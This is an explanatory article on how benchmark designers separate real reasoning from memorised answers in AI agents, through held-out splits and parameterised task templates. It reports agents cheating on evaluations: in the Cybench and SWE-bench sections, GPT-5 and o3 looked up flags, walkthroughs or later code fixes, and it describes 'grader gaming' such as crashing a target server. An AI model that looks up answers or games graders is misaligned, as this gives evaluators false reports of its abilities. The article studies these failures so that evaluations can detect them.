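# Telling reasoning from memorised answers in AI agent benchmarks: held-out splits and parameterised problems

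## What memorised answers and overfitting are, and why agent scores can hide them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, through tools or inside an environment such as a website or a game. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each result. People use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, but these predictions can be wrong because an agent can produce the right result by a method that works only on that one task. Researchers use two kinds of test to catch this. In one, they hold back some problems so that nobody can tailor an agent to them. In the other, they rewrite a problem as a template, with its numbers, names or layout left open, and check whether the agent still succeeds when a program fills in new values.

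Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that most definitions of "agent" treat being an agent as a matter of degree. Under these definitions, a system is more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself decides what happens next.

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, has used it to evaluate models. In one exercise, the agent is given a vulnerable program and must extract a secret string, the flag. The model reads the task and proposes a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step, until the model submits a string or the budget runs out. The harness supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and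 control loop. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as what is being evaluated.

### Four routes to the same flag

The scorer checks whether the agent's string matches the stored flag, and a match can come about in several ways. The agent may have found and exploited the weakness, using steps that would also work against another program with the same flaw. The flag may have been in the model's training data, since competitors often post write-ups after a contest. The agent may have found such a write-up on the web during the test. Or its developers may have watched it fail on these 40 exercises and added instructions to the harness that fit these exercises and few others. All of these earn the same point, but only the first gives any reason to expect success on a new exercise.

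Contamination means that a model has been exposed to test problems or answers, either in training, where it can later recall them, or by looking them up during the test. Contamination through training can happen without anyone intending to cheat. *TensorBench* (2026) notes that coding benchmark authors publish their tasks and reference solutions on the web, and later training corpora may include them.

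Lookup is a newer problem created by tools. CAISI calls it solution contamination, which means that the agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not mean it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the task imitates. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so cannot have leaked into its training data. It can also happen without internet access. A code repository may include its own later history, including the fix the agent is supposed to devise, and test authors may leave solution files in the environment. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could reach.

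CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. On Cybench, it found three in which GPT-5 took a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one for the older model o3. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real software bugs that maintainers have since fixed, o3 twice read a newer version of the code. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, and present these rates as lower bounds. Current agents may also cheat more often than these rates suggest, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5, the stronger of the two models that cheated on Cybench, succeeded more often than o3.

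Some lookups are legitimate, since looking things up is a research agent's job. Under NIST's *Background*, whether a lookup is legitimate depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or should have understood about the rules. CAISI also distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent looks up a correct answer such as a flag, from "grader gaming", in which it gets a false pass by satisfying the automatic check without doing the task. For instance, an agent might crash a server that it was supposed to break into through a particular flaw.

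*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a turn-by-turn study of search agents answering medical exam questions. On MedQA, a set drawn from US licensing exams, one agent retrieved a page with both question and answer at 39 turns. Its provisional answer was right in 3 of the 39 cases before the retrieval and in 35 after it, although missing provisional answers were counted as wrong, which lowers the "before" figure. The paper estimates that lookup inflated whole benchmark scores by no more than 4%, partly because the agents would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the share of questions exposed is not a measure of how much the score was inflated. Even the 97% may include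 memorised answers, since exam-preparation sites have copied these questions for years and the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

### Tuning the harness to the test

Overfitting means fitting a model or harness to particular test cases in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Kapoor and colleagues consider it a more serious danger for agent benchmarks than contaminated training data. Agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the harness. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks and found that 7 had neither a held-out set nor a stated plan for one.

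Kapoor and colleagues use the example of STeP, which at the time led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than its nearest rival. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For instance, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent added a set suffix to the web address, which works until the site changes its address scheme. Kapoor and colleagues grant that this made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance. But the 35.8% score is misleading as an estimate of how STeP would perform on unfamiliar websites.

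By 2026 developers had begun to automate such tuning. In harness evolution, a coding agent reads the logs of failed runs, rewrites the harness, retests it and repeats. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work for using the same tasks to search for harnesses and to report results. They split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among candidates and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the initial and evolved harnesses both scored 63.2% on the 34 held-out tasks.

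The experiment shows that the search produced no measurable improvement that carried over to new tasks, which is a milder conclusion than the severe overfitting they infer. Even when they ran the search and the final test on the same tasks, the single-attempt score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 tasks, each one is worth about three points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) summarises several other studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

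Held-out tasks can miss overfitting to a benchmark's conventions, because they usually share those conventions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of OfficeQA, where agents answer questions from US Treasury bulletins. In these bulletins, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions of dollars, are directly above a table. A harness rule for having the model look for the unit there will also help on held-out questions, but may fail on documents with a different layout. To detect this kind of dependence, Zhu and colleagues keep the tasks the same and change how they are presented. On 21 held-out software tasks, one evolved harness scored 8.57 points higher than its starting version. The gain fell to 3.81 points after they changed the formatting of the task text and the order of fields in the tools' output. That drop is equivalent to one task, so the result illustrates the problem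 but doesn't reliably measure its size.

### Out of which distribution?

A distribution describes which problems come up, how often, and with which answers. The training distribution is the one the model's training data came from. Test cases that follow it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) writes a distribution as p(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its correct output y, and calls a test OOD when this probability differs between two datasets.

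A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to another dataset, so a claim that a test is OOD has no clear meaning unless it names both. Suppose developers tune an agent on equations with two-digit coefficients and then test it on equations with four-digit ones. The test is OOD relative to their development cases, but almost certainly not relative to the text the model was pretrained on, which is full of four-digit numbers. Conversely, a newly written puzzle can be absent from all pretraining data and still closely resemble the benchmark's published examples.

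Each comparison checks for a different problem. If the test differs from the development cases, a good score is evidence that the harness was not overfitted to those cases, but the model may still have recalled the answers. Ruling out recall requires comparing the test with the pretraining data, which developers seldom release. Comparing it with the benchmark's published examples is easier because anyone can inspect them, and it shows whether familiarity with those examples accounts for the score.

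Researchers often don't check whether their test data differs from the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and used the category "assumed shift" for experiments whose authors claimed such a difference without checking it. The share of these experiments had grown over the preceding years, probably because training corpora had become too large, and too often private, to examine. In image recognition, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the distorted photographs in older out-of-distribution tests may no longer be unfamiliar to models trained on images from the whole web, so rising scores could reflect exposure to the distortions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

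One way to be certain that test material is new to a model is to control its training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typing errors, which were therefore new to it. Nobody can be as confident that a typing error is new to a commercial model.

### Memorisation as a pattern of success and failure

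Since outsiders can rarely search the training data, they define memorisation by behaviour. A model has memorised a problem if it solves the problem but fails after a change that a correct method would still handle. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, compare this to a student who has drilled practice questions and fails when the exam alters one slightly. Their memorisation score is the share of all problems that the model solves in their original form but does not solve consistently after small changes that keep the difficulty similar. A low score can mean either that the model has a sound method or that it solves almost nothing, so the score is only informative alongside accuracy.

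A test for memorisation can change a problem's numbers or only its wording. For example, a word problem might ask how much someone earns for five hours' work at 12 dollars an hour. If the wage rises to 14 dollars, the answer changes from 60 to 70, and a model that still answers 60 is probably recalling the old answer. This is much stronger evidence of recall than a different wrong answer, which may be an arithmetic slip. If only the wording changes, the answer is still 60, and a model that now fails was perhaps relying on the familiar wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out both tests, because models could sometimes answer school mathematics questions without any written reasoning.

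Most competent work involves both remembering and reasoning, so neither test sorts models into those that do one and those that do the other. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the textbook formula, for example, recalls the method and computes the answer. An agent's fifty-step run may combine a remembered command, documentation it has just read and a calculation it has never done before. Under the working definition, a recalled method counts as success if it works on new values. This definition suits anyone who wants to forecast performance, but it doesn't measure how original the method was.

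A model can even recall and compute an answer to the same problem. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit additions and gave 5% of the training sums a wrong answer. The models learned to reproduce the wrong answers almost perfectly. But when the researchers decoded the models' internal activity on those sums, they found the correct first digit about half the time at the third of four layers, and the memorised wrong digit only about a tenth of the time. By the fourth layer the wrong digit had almost completely taken over, so the models were still doing the addition and then overriding the result. Xie and colleagues found a related pattern in larger models trained on logic puzzles. As these models memorised more of the training puzzles, they also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Showing that a model has memorised some answers therefore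 doesn't show that it lacks a method for solving the problems.

### The basic comparison

Most of the tests for memorisation and overfitting come down to one subtraction. Researchers run the same agent on a set of original problems and on a set of variants, which are the same problems with changed values or wording, and compute

score gap = score on originals − score on variants

An agent that solves 80% of the original problems and 65% of the variants, or of a held-out set, has a gap of 15 percentage points. What the gap means depends on whether the two sets are equally hard. The standard cautionary example comes from image recognition. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two widely used benchmarks in 2019, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely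 carried over to the new ones, which suggests that overfitting to the old images was not the main cause of the fall.

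## How one problem becomes a template with many instances

To compute a score gap, a researcher needs variants with known correct answers, usually more than anyone would want to write by hand, so benchmark authors generate them from templates. A template has open values, called parameters, and a rule that computes the correct answer for any values the author allows. Each set of values produces a concrete problem, called an instance.

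### Building a template from a word problem

Suppose the source problem is "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The answer is 8 dollars. The template writer first marks what may vary, such as the buyer's name, the number of notebooks *n*, the price *p* and the value of the banknote *b*. The rest of the wording stays fixed.

Next, the author sets a range for each parameter and adds constraints between them. Here, *n* and *p* are whole numbers from 2 to 9, and *b* is 20 or 50. The cost must be less than the banknote, so *np* < *b*. The author then writes a program that computes the answer, which here is just *b* − *np*. Another piece of code puts the values into the text and must keep the grammar right, for example by changing "she" to "he" when Maya becomes Omar.

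To check the program, the author can confirm that it returns 8 for the source problem's values and have a person independently solve a sample of instances. The generator records its seed, the number that fixes its random choices, so that anyone with the same code can reproduce the instance.

Let *T* be the template and θ a full set of parameter values, here (name, *n*, *p*, *b*). The generator draws θ from a distribution *P*(θ), which determines which values can occur together and how often. *T*(θ) is the resulting problem and *g*(θ) is its correct answer, which in this example is *b* − *np*. An agent's score on the template estimates the probability that it answers *T*(θ) correctly when θ is drawn from *P*(θ).

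Three draws might look like this:

| Name | *n* | *p* | *b* | Cost *np* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5 | 6 | 50 | 30 | Accepted, *g*(θ) = 20 |
| Lena | 8 | 9 | 50 | 72 | Rejected, because the cost exceeds the banknote |
| Ivan | 6 | 7 | 50 | 42 | Accepted, *g*(θ) = 8 |

Ivan's problem is valid, but it can't detect recall, because a model that has memorised the answer to Maya's problem would also give 8. Besides Maya's, the template allows 76 combinations of *n*, *p* and *b*, and five of them give 8, so a model that always answered 8 would score nearly 7%. To detect recall, an author can require the answer to differ from the original.

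Constraints also change which problems come up. The generator picks each banknote half the time, but the rule *np* < *b* rejects 41 of the 64 combinations of *n* and *p* for the 20-dollar note and only 10 of 64 for the 50-dollar note. As a result, 70% of the remaining combinations involve the 50-dollar note, and a score on this template reflects that mix.

### Incidentals and radicals

Educational testing researchers study templates under the name automatic item generation, where an item is a test question. Irvine and Kyllonen edited an early book on the subject in 2002, and Gierl and Haladyna edited another in 2013. Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Automated Item Generation*, compare a template to a mould and note that a single one can yield thousands of items. Testing agencies want many equally hard versions of a question so that they can fairly compare candidates who sit different versions, and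 researchers who measure a score gap also need versions that are equally hard.

Irvine divided a template's parameters into incidentals and radicals. Gierl, Zhou and Alves explain in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that incidentals are surface features that do not alter an item's difficulty, while radicals are deeper features that do. If the author changes only incidentals, the variants should be as hard as the originals, which makes a gap between their scores easier to interpret.

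Nobody can be sure in advance which parameters are radicals and which are incidentals. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) describes incidentals as features "assumed" not to influence properties such as difficulty. In the notebook problem, the buyer's name looks incidental, and the price may too, but changing the price can change the difficulty, because many people find 7 × 8 harder than 2 × 5. Language models may struggle with other things, such as unusual names or long numbers, so a parameter that makes no difference to people may still be a radical for a model.

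Even for human test-takers, content that looks incidental can be related to how well a test item works. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kilmen and Bulut, who found that items with higher average semantic similarity separated strong candidates from weak ones less well (lower discrimination). This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to check whether incidental content affects results.

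The label "incidental" is therefore a hypothesis. A researcher can test it by redrawing the labelled parameter many times, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the success rate changes. The comparison should leave out the published instance, because if a model has memorised it, any change will lower the score and make an incidental parameter look like a radical.

GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of templates built from school mathematics questions, varies the names and numbers in each one. Agent tasks have many more details that can be varied.

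### Regenerating the environment

An instance of a word problem consists of a text and an answer. An instance of an agent task also includes files, tools, a starting state and a grader, the program that checks the result. All of these parts have to agree with the same parameter values.

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payment app with the template "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". If the amount changes from 20 to 300 dollars, the account must hold at least 300 dollars. If the recipient changes, the new person must exist in the app's data. The grader must check for the new amount and recipient, and the starting data must not already contain the requested transfer. An author who changes only the instruction could create an impossible task, or one whose grader fails an agent that did the right thing.

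The DigiWorld benchmark has 15 purpose-built Android apps. For each attempt, a program loads a database that fits the instance. The agent uses the app by tapping, typing and scrolling, and the grader compares the app's final data with its initial data. The benchmark varies the values in the instruction, the existing user data, the app's visual theme and the screen on which the agent starts. Automatic checks discard invalid combinations in advance, which leaves over 3.2 million.

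D'Oro and colleagues also showed that a script can match a strong model without looking at the screen if the starting state never changes. They recorded Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes. The script scored 71.1%, and the model scored 70.6%.

The script can beat its source because it needs only one success to copy. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* recorded attempts succeeds is

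1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When nothing in the environment is random, a script that replays a successful recorded attempt succeeds every time. If a model succeeds half the time, the script would have an expected score of 87.5% after three recorded attempts. On DigiWorld, where the environment changes between attempts, the script scored 6.9%, against 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its successes came from simple navigation tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

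The experiment proves that a memorised sequence of actions can earn a high score on OSWorld, but not that any model earned its score that way, since the models do look at the screen and choose their actions.

DigiWorld can also be used to test which parameters are incidental. D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. Success rates shifted by 9 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and on what had changed. Even changing the visual theme, which most designers would probably call incidental, had an effect in this range. Some of the shift may be due to chance, because a model can succeed on one run of a configuration and fail on another.

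### AndroidWorld: phone tasks from a seed

DigiWorld's approach builds on *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), which has 116 task templates for 20 existing Android apps. An earlier benchmark, MiniWoB++, did something similar with small artificial web pages. Researchers still use AndroidWorld, and *MAPLE* (November 2026), a paper on a phone-operating agent, treats it as a baseline test.

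In AndroidWorld, the seed determines the parameters, and the parameters determine both the starting state and what counts as success. In one template, the agent must send a given message to a given phone number. A program grades the attempt by searching the phone's message database for that text and number, so the agent can reach the goal by any route. Each template has its own code for setting up the phone, checking the result and cleaning up afterwards. The benchmark uses fixed versions of the operating system and the apps, and it resets the clock to the same minute on October 15, 2023 before every task. Otherwise, a task such as adding a calendar event "tomorrow" could change from day to day even with the same seed.

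Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, with three different seeds, and it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. With 116 tasks scored mostly as pass or fail, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about four points, so the three scores are weak evidence about whether the parameters matter, although the paper describes the variation as significant.

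A second, more informative experiment compared repeated attempts at one fixed instance with attempts at redrawn instances, on a subset of tasks with 20 trials for each task. The agent failed the fixed instances of tasks that involved adding or editing something, but it solved redrawn instances of them fairly often. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and for editing a note. The fixed instances happened to be hard. New values can change a task's difficulty by requiring different actions, such as scrolling to a hidden item or typing a longer text, so some of AndroidWorld's parameters are radicals.

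A benchmark with only one instance of each task can underrate or overrate an agent by chance. A lower score on a new seed is also weak evidence of memorisation, because the new seed may have produced harder tasks. A researcher would need to average over many seeds to tell the two explanations apart.

### AgentLTL: generating the correct steps along with the answer

AndroidWorld's grader checks only the end result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also generates a full record of the correct steps. The agent receives a written procedure and tools with meaningless names, such as "tool_a", which perform fixed calculations on whole numbers. General knowledge helps little because the tools' results determine the answer.

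A template, a difficulty level and a seed together identify each instance. A program uses these three values to write the prompt, then carries out the procedure itself. It stores the final answer and the correct trace, which records each tool call with its inputs and result. From the trace, it also derives a list of conditions, such as which tools the agent must call, in what order and with what inputs. The grader can then check the agent's steps against these conditions without using another model as a judge.

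In one of the 12 templates, the agent calls tool_a with the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. It adds each even result to a running total, adds double each odd result, and stops when the total reaches a target. At the lowest difficulty the target is 10. The tool returns 2 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the total goes from 2 to 12 and the answer is 12. The procedure is the same at the highest difficulty, but the target is 200, which takes 33 calls by the published formula.

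The seed appears to have no effect on this template. The target depends only on the difficulty, and the tool's result depends only on its input, so the benchmark's two seeds, 42 and 123, should produce the same problem. Other templates start from a list of numbers that does depend on the seed, but the formula for the list repeats every 50 seeds. The number of distinct instances is therefore a better measure of a benchmark's variety than the number of available seeds, which can be far larger.

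The stored traces allow an agent's procedure to be checked separately from its answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 68.6% of those checks but answered correctly only 43.3% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many ordering errors arise when a model bundles calls that it should make one after another. An ordering error alone is therefore not evidence that the model recalled the answer, but a trace can show whether the agent made the calls from which the answer follows.

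Elkoussy and Perez also used their generator to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates. When they tested it on the same templates with new values, its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 67.5%. On two templates left out of training, it rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, though that test had only 39 instances. The model had learned something that carried over to new procedures, but a test that changed only the values would have overstated how much.

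### AgentCE-Bench: difficulty as a setting

Most of the parameters so far were meant not to affect difficulty. Some authors add radicals, which are parameters that do affect it, to control the difficulty and see where an agent starts to fail. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *AgentCE-Bench*, where the agent completes a partly filled plan, such as a course timetable with five rows and seven columns.

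The generator first fills the whole grid with a solution and derives overall rules from it, such as a cap on the total price of all courses. Then it empties some cells, called hidden slots, and offers 25 candidates for each. One candidate is the original entry. Others break a rule for that cell, such as a limit on the price of a single course, so the agent can rule them out individually. The rest are decoys, which satisfy the rule for their cell but break an overall rule once the grid is full.

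The rules come from a finished grid, so every instance has at least one solution. To ensure there is only one, the generator fills the slots in a fixed order and tests each decoy before accepting it. When all later slots hold their original entries, the decoy must break an overall rule for every possible mix of original entries and decoys in the earlier slots. This excludes every wrong solution, because any wrong grid that satisfies the rules for individual cells has a last decoy with only original entries after it, and the test of that decoy has already ruled the grid out.

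The number of hidden slots controls how long the task is, and the number of decoys controls how hard it is. Yang and colleagues checked both effects on three models of different sizes. With no decoys, the models needed more steps as the number of hidden slots grew. With 15 hidden slots, all three scored lower as the number of decoys increased. In the full benchmark, scores ranged from 0.6% for the smallest model to 84.9% for the largest. But each combination of slots and decoys occurs only once per subject area, so a model's score at any one setting is based on six tasks.

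The six subject areas, which include courses, meals, travel and computer parts, use the same kind of grid with different items and attributes, so the subject presumably doesn't matter. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 68.5% and 79.6% across the areas, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored between 25.9% and 46.3%. With 54 tasks per area, much of either spread could be due to chance. The scores are consistent with the subject not mattering, but there are too few tasks to confirm it, particularly for the smaller model.

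### BeTaL: letting a model choose the parameters

In AgentCE-Bench, people chose the settings and then observed how hard the tasks were. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) instead specified how often a model should succeed and asked a second model to find parameters that would produce that success rate. They developed this method, called BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), partly because parameters drawn at random often give trivial or unsolvable problems.

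The designer model receives a description of the template, the list of parameters and the target success rate ρ. It proposes parameter values, and a program uses them to generate a small set of problems. The model under test attempts these problems, which gives a measured success rate ρ̂. The designer then receives its earlier proposals with their results and proposes new values. After ten rounds, the method keeps the proposal whose success rate was closest to the target, meaning the one with the smallest |ρ̂ − ρ|.

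Dsouza and colleagues tried this with three kinds of task: finding a sequence of arithmetic operations, tracking objects on a rotating board and handling airline customers' requests. They set targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for o4-mini. With GPT-5 as the designer, results on freshly generated problems differed from the targets by an average of 9.0 points for arithmetic, 5.3 for the board and 13.2 for the airline tasks. With a simpler search, which drew parameters at random and reused the more successful ones, the differences were 13.1, 8.4 and 21.3 points.

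BeTaL came closer to the target difficulty than this simpler search for all three designer models and all three kinds of task, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Dsouza and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, and the margins of error are often as large as the misses. For the airline tasks with GPT-5, both methods have a margin of about ±10 points.

A benchmark made this way can't measure the ability of the model it was tuned on. If a designer adjusts the problems until o4-mini solves half of them, o4-mini's score of 50% reflects the designer's target, though other models' scores on the same problems are still informative. The same caution applies to tuning variants to be as hard as the originals. If designers tuned the variants until the suspect model scored equally well on both sets, they would remove the gap they wanted to measure. They would need to match the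 difficulty with a different model, preferably one that has never seen the originals.

### GSM-Agent: a different task with the same answer

Turning an existing problem into an agent task doesn't necessarily test for memorisation, even if scores fall sharply. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) split each problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, into its question and its premises. They then had a language model write a separate document for each premise. A problem about two people buying apples might become a question about who paid more, with the prices and quantities spread across receipts and order slips. The agent sees only the question and has to find the documents with a search tool that returns five results at a time.

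All documents sit in one database, so the problems had to stay distinct. If two problems both mention Alice's spending, a search could return the wrong purchase. Zhu and colleagues gave names to unnamed characters and assigned different dates to problems that share a name. They also removed names from the text of 30% of the documents, so that an agent couldn't find everything by searching for the main character's name. They kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given all the relevant documents. This left 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents.

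On a sample of 100 problems, o3 answered 68% correctly, GPT-5 67%, and DeepSeek-V3 19%. When the prompt contained all the necessary documents, GPT-5 scored about 33 percentage points higher, and some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, scored up to 80 points higher.

Memorisation can't explain these drops, though they are as large as one might expect from a model that had memorised GSM8K. The procedure changes names and dates but not quantities, so a remembered answer would still be correct. However, the agent must now find the information. GPT-5 found all the relevant documents in 52% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 8%, after less than one search per task on average.

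Scores also depended on how much the models had to search through. When Zhu and colleagues shrank the database to a sixteenth of its size, o3's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 25% to 54%. The smaller database contains fewer problems, but they come from the same source and need the same kind of arithmetic.

Any memorisation in GSM-Agent would make the drops smaller. GPT-5 answered 67% of the questions correctly but found all the documents for only 52%. When it answered correctly without all the documents, it may not have needed them all, may have guessed, or may have remembered the answer from GSM8K. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to redraw the numbers in the documents and recompute the answers.

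## What can be held out: instances, parameter ranges, templates, rules and environments

When researchers only redraw the values in a template, they hold out very little. The agent sees new numbers or names, but the type of task, rules and environment are still the ones its developers worked with. Researchers can also hold out ranges of values, whole templates, rules or environments, each of which exposes shortcuts that redrawing values would miss.

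### Describing a task by its context

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has a formal way to describe these choices. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from the Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, a reward and the probability of each next state after an action. A contextual Markov decision process adds a variable *c*, the context, which the environment draws from a distribution *p*(*c*) at the start of each attempt and keeps fixed until the attempt ends. The context determines the starting state, what the agent can observe, what its actions do and what earns a reward. The parameter values of a template similarly fix the details of one problem.

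Researchers then choose a set of training contexts, *C*_train, and a set of test contexts, *C*_test. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let *R*(π, *C*) be its average reward over the contexts in *C*. The generalisation gap is

gap = *R*(π, *C*_train) − *R*(π, *C*_test)

This is the score gap with training contexts replacing the original problems. For a language-model agent, the contexts that developers used while building the harness count as training contexts, even if nobody retrained the model. The survey recommends reporting the gap alongside the test score, because an agent that acts at random also has a gap of about zero.

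In a simulated house, for example, the context could be *c* = (layout, object, goal). The development kitchens have either 4 to 6 drawers or 10 to 12. The agent practises cooling apples, cooling potatoes, heating potatoes and heating mugs. In the context (kitchen 7, apple, cool), it has to find the apple, chill it in the fridge and put it on the table. The test could differ from these cases in seven ways, listed here by how much of the task changes.

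| What the test holds out | Example | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same ranges | Cool an apple in another kitchen with 5 drawers | Replaying a stored answer or series of actions | Separate routines for small and large kitchens |
| Values between those seen | A kitchen with 8 drawers | Separate routines for small and large kitchens | A built-in limit, such as opening only 12 drawers |
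| Values outside the range | A kitchen with 30 drawers | The built-in limit | A stored routine for each pair of object and goal |
| New combinations of known parts | Cool a mug | A stored routine for each pair | A stored routine for each goal |
| Unseen templates | Put two potatoes in the sink | A stored routine for each goal | Fixed assumptions about how the house works |
| Altered rules | The fridge heats and the microwave cools | Those fixed assumptions | Code that fits only this simulator's commands |
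| Unseen environments or domains | Another simulator, or a shopping website | Code that fits only this simulator | Knowledge of the new environment from pretraining |

A test further down the table doesn't replace the ones above it. An agent might handle the two potatoes in a kitchen with 5 drawers and still fail in one with 30. The table also doesn't rank the tests by difficulty. The survey's expected order, from easiest to hardest, is values between those seen, new combinations, numbers outside the range and entirely new categories. That order applies to agents that learn only from their training contexts. A language model may have learned how to search 30 drawers in pretraining, in which case its success reveals little about what its developers' harness contributes.

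To run most of these tests, researchers need to control each part of the context separately. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, a seed determines the whole level. The standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels, which detects whether an agent has memorised its training levels. But researchers must work out how the generator uses its seed before they can request a level with more obstacles than any in training. The survey therefore recommends generators that fill in the details at random but let researchers set the main factors. Benchmark designers can use the same approach outside games, as in RSI-PDEbench, which tests scientific agents on equations.

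### How general the agent is supposed to be

How much a benchmark should hold out depends on what people want to infer from its scores. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality and argue that a more general agent needs a held-out set that differs more from the development set. They sorted 17 benchmarks by level and checked whether each had a suitable holdout.

| What the score should predict | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
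|---|---|---|
| Success on one task under fixed conditions | New cases from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Success on one task as conditions change | Cases from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Success on any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Success across domains | Domains | 0 of 2 |

Of the 17 benchmarks, 12 lacked a suitable holdout. Seven of these had no holdout and no plan for one, and the other five had held-out cases that were too similar to the rest. Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for stated plans, so fewer than five benchmarks had a suitable holdout that developers could use.

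These counts depend on what each benchmark is meant to test, which Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess because its developers had not said. They classed ALFWorld, a simulated household, as a test of any household task, and judged its holdout inadequate because the held-out tasks belong to the same six types as the training tasks. The same holdout would be adequate if ALFWorld were meant only to test those six types in new rooms. They classed ScienceWorld, which contains 30 kinds of school science task, as a test of a single task, and judged its holdout adequate. If they had classed it as a test of any science task, its holdout would have been inadequate too.

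WebArena, the benchmark on which the STeP agent led with hand-written procedures, has no suitable holdout. It should hold out changed versions of its sites if it is meant to test particular tasks on those sites, or new sites and new tasks if it is meant to test web browsing in general. Even small weaknesses in hand-written procedures add up over a long task. If an agent calls 30 procedures and a site update has an independent 1% chance of breaking each one, the agent has only a 74% chance of completing the task without hitting a broken procedure.

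### The splits in four benchmarks

ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, Mind2Web and AppWorld all include test data described as new to the agent, but they hold out different things. In *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the agent moves through rooms by text commands and does chores such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. In *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), it does experiments in a text simulation, such as wiring a metal fork into a circuit to see whether the fork conducts electricity. *Mind2Web* (2023) contains 2,350 tasks on saved copies of real websites. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, which the agent operates by writing code. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 750 tasks created from 250 scenarios.

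| Benchmark | Test cases close to training | More distant test cases | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 140 tasks in known rooms, with objects moved | 134 tasks in new rooms | The six task types |
| ScienceWorld | No separate set | A quarter of 7,200 variations, some with new substances, animals or plants | The 30 kinds of task |
| Mind2Web | 252 tasks, mostly on known websites | 177 tasks on new websites and 912 in new domains | Clicking, typing and selecting |
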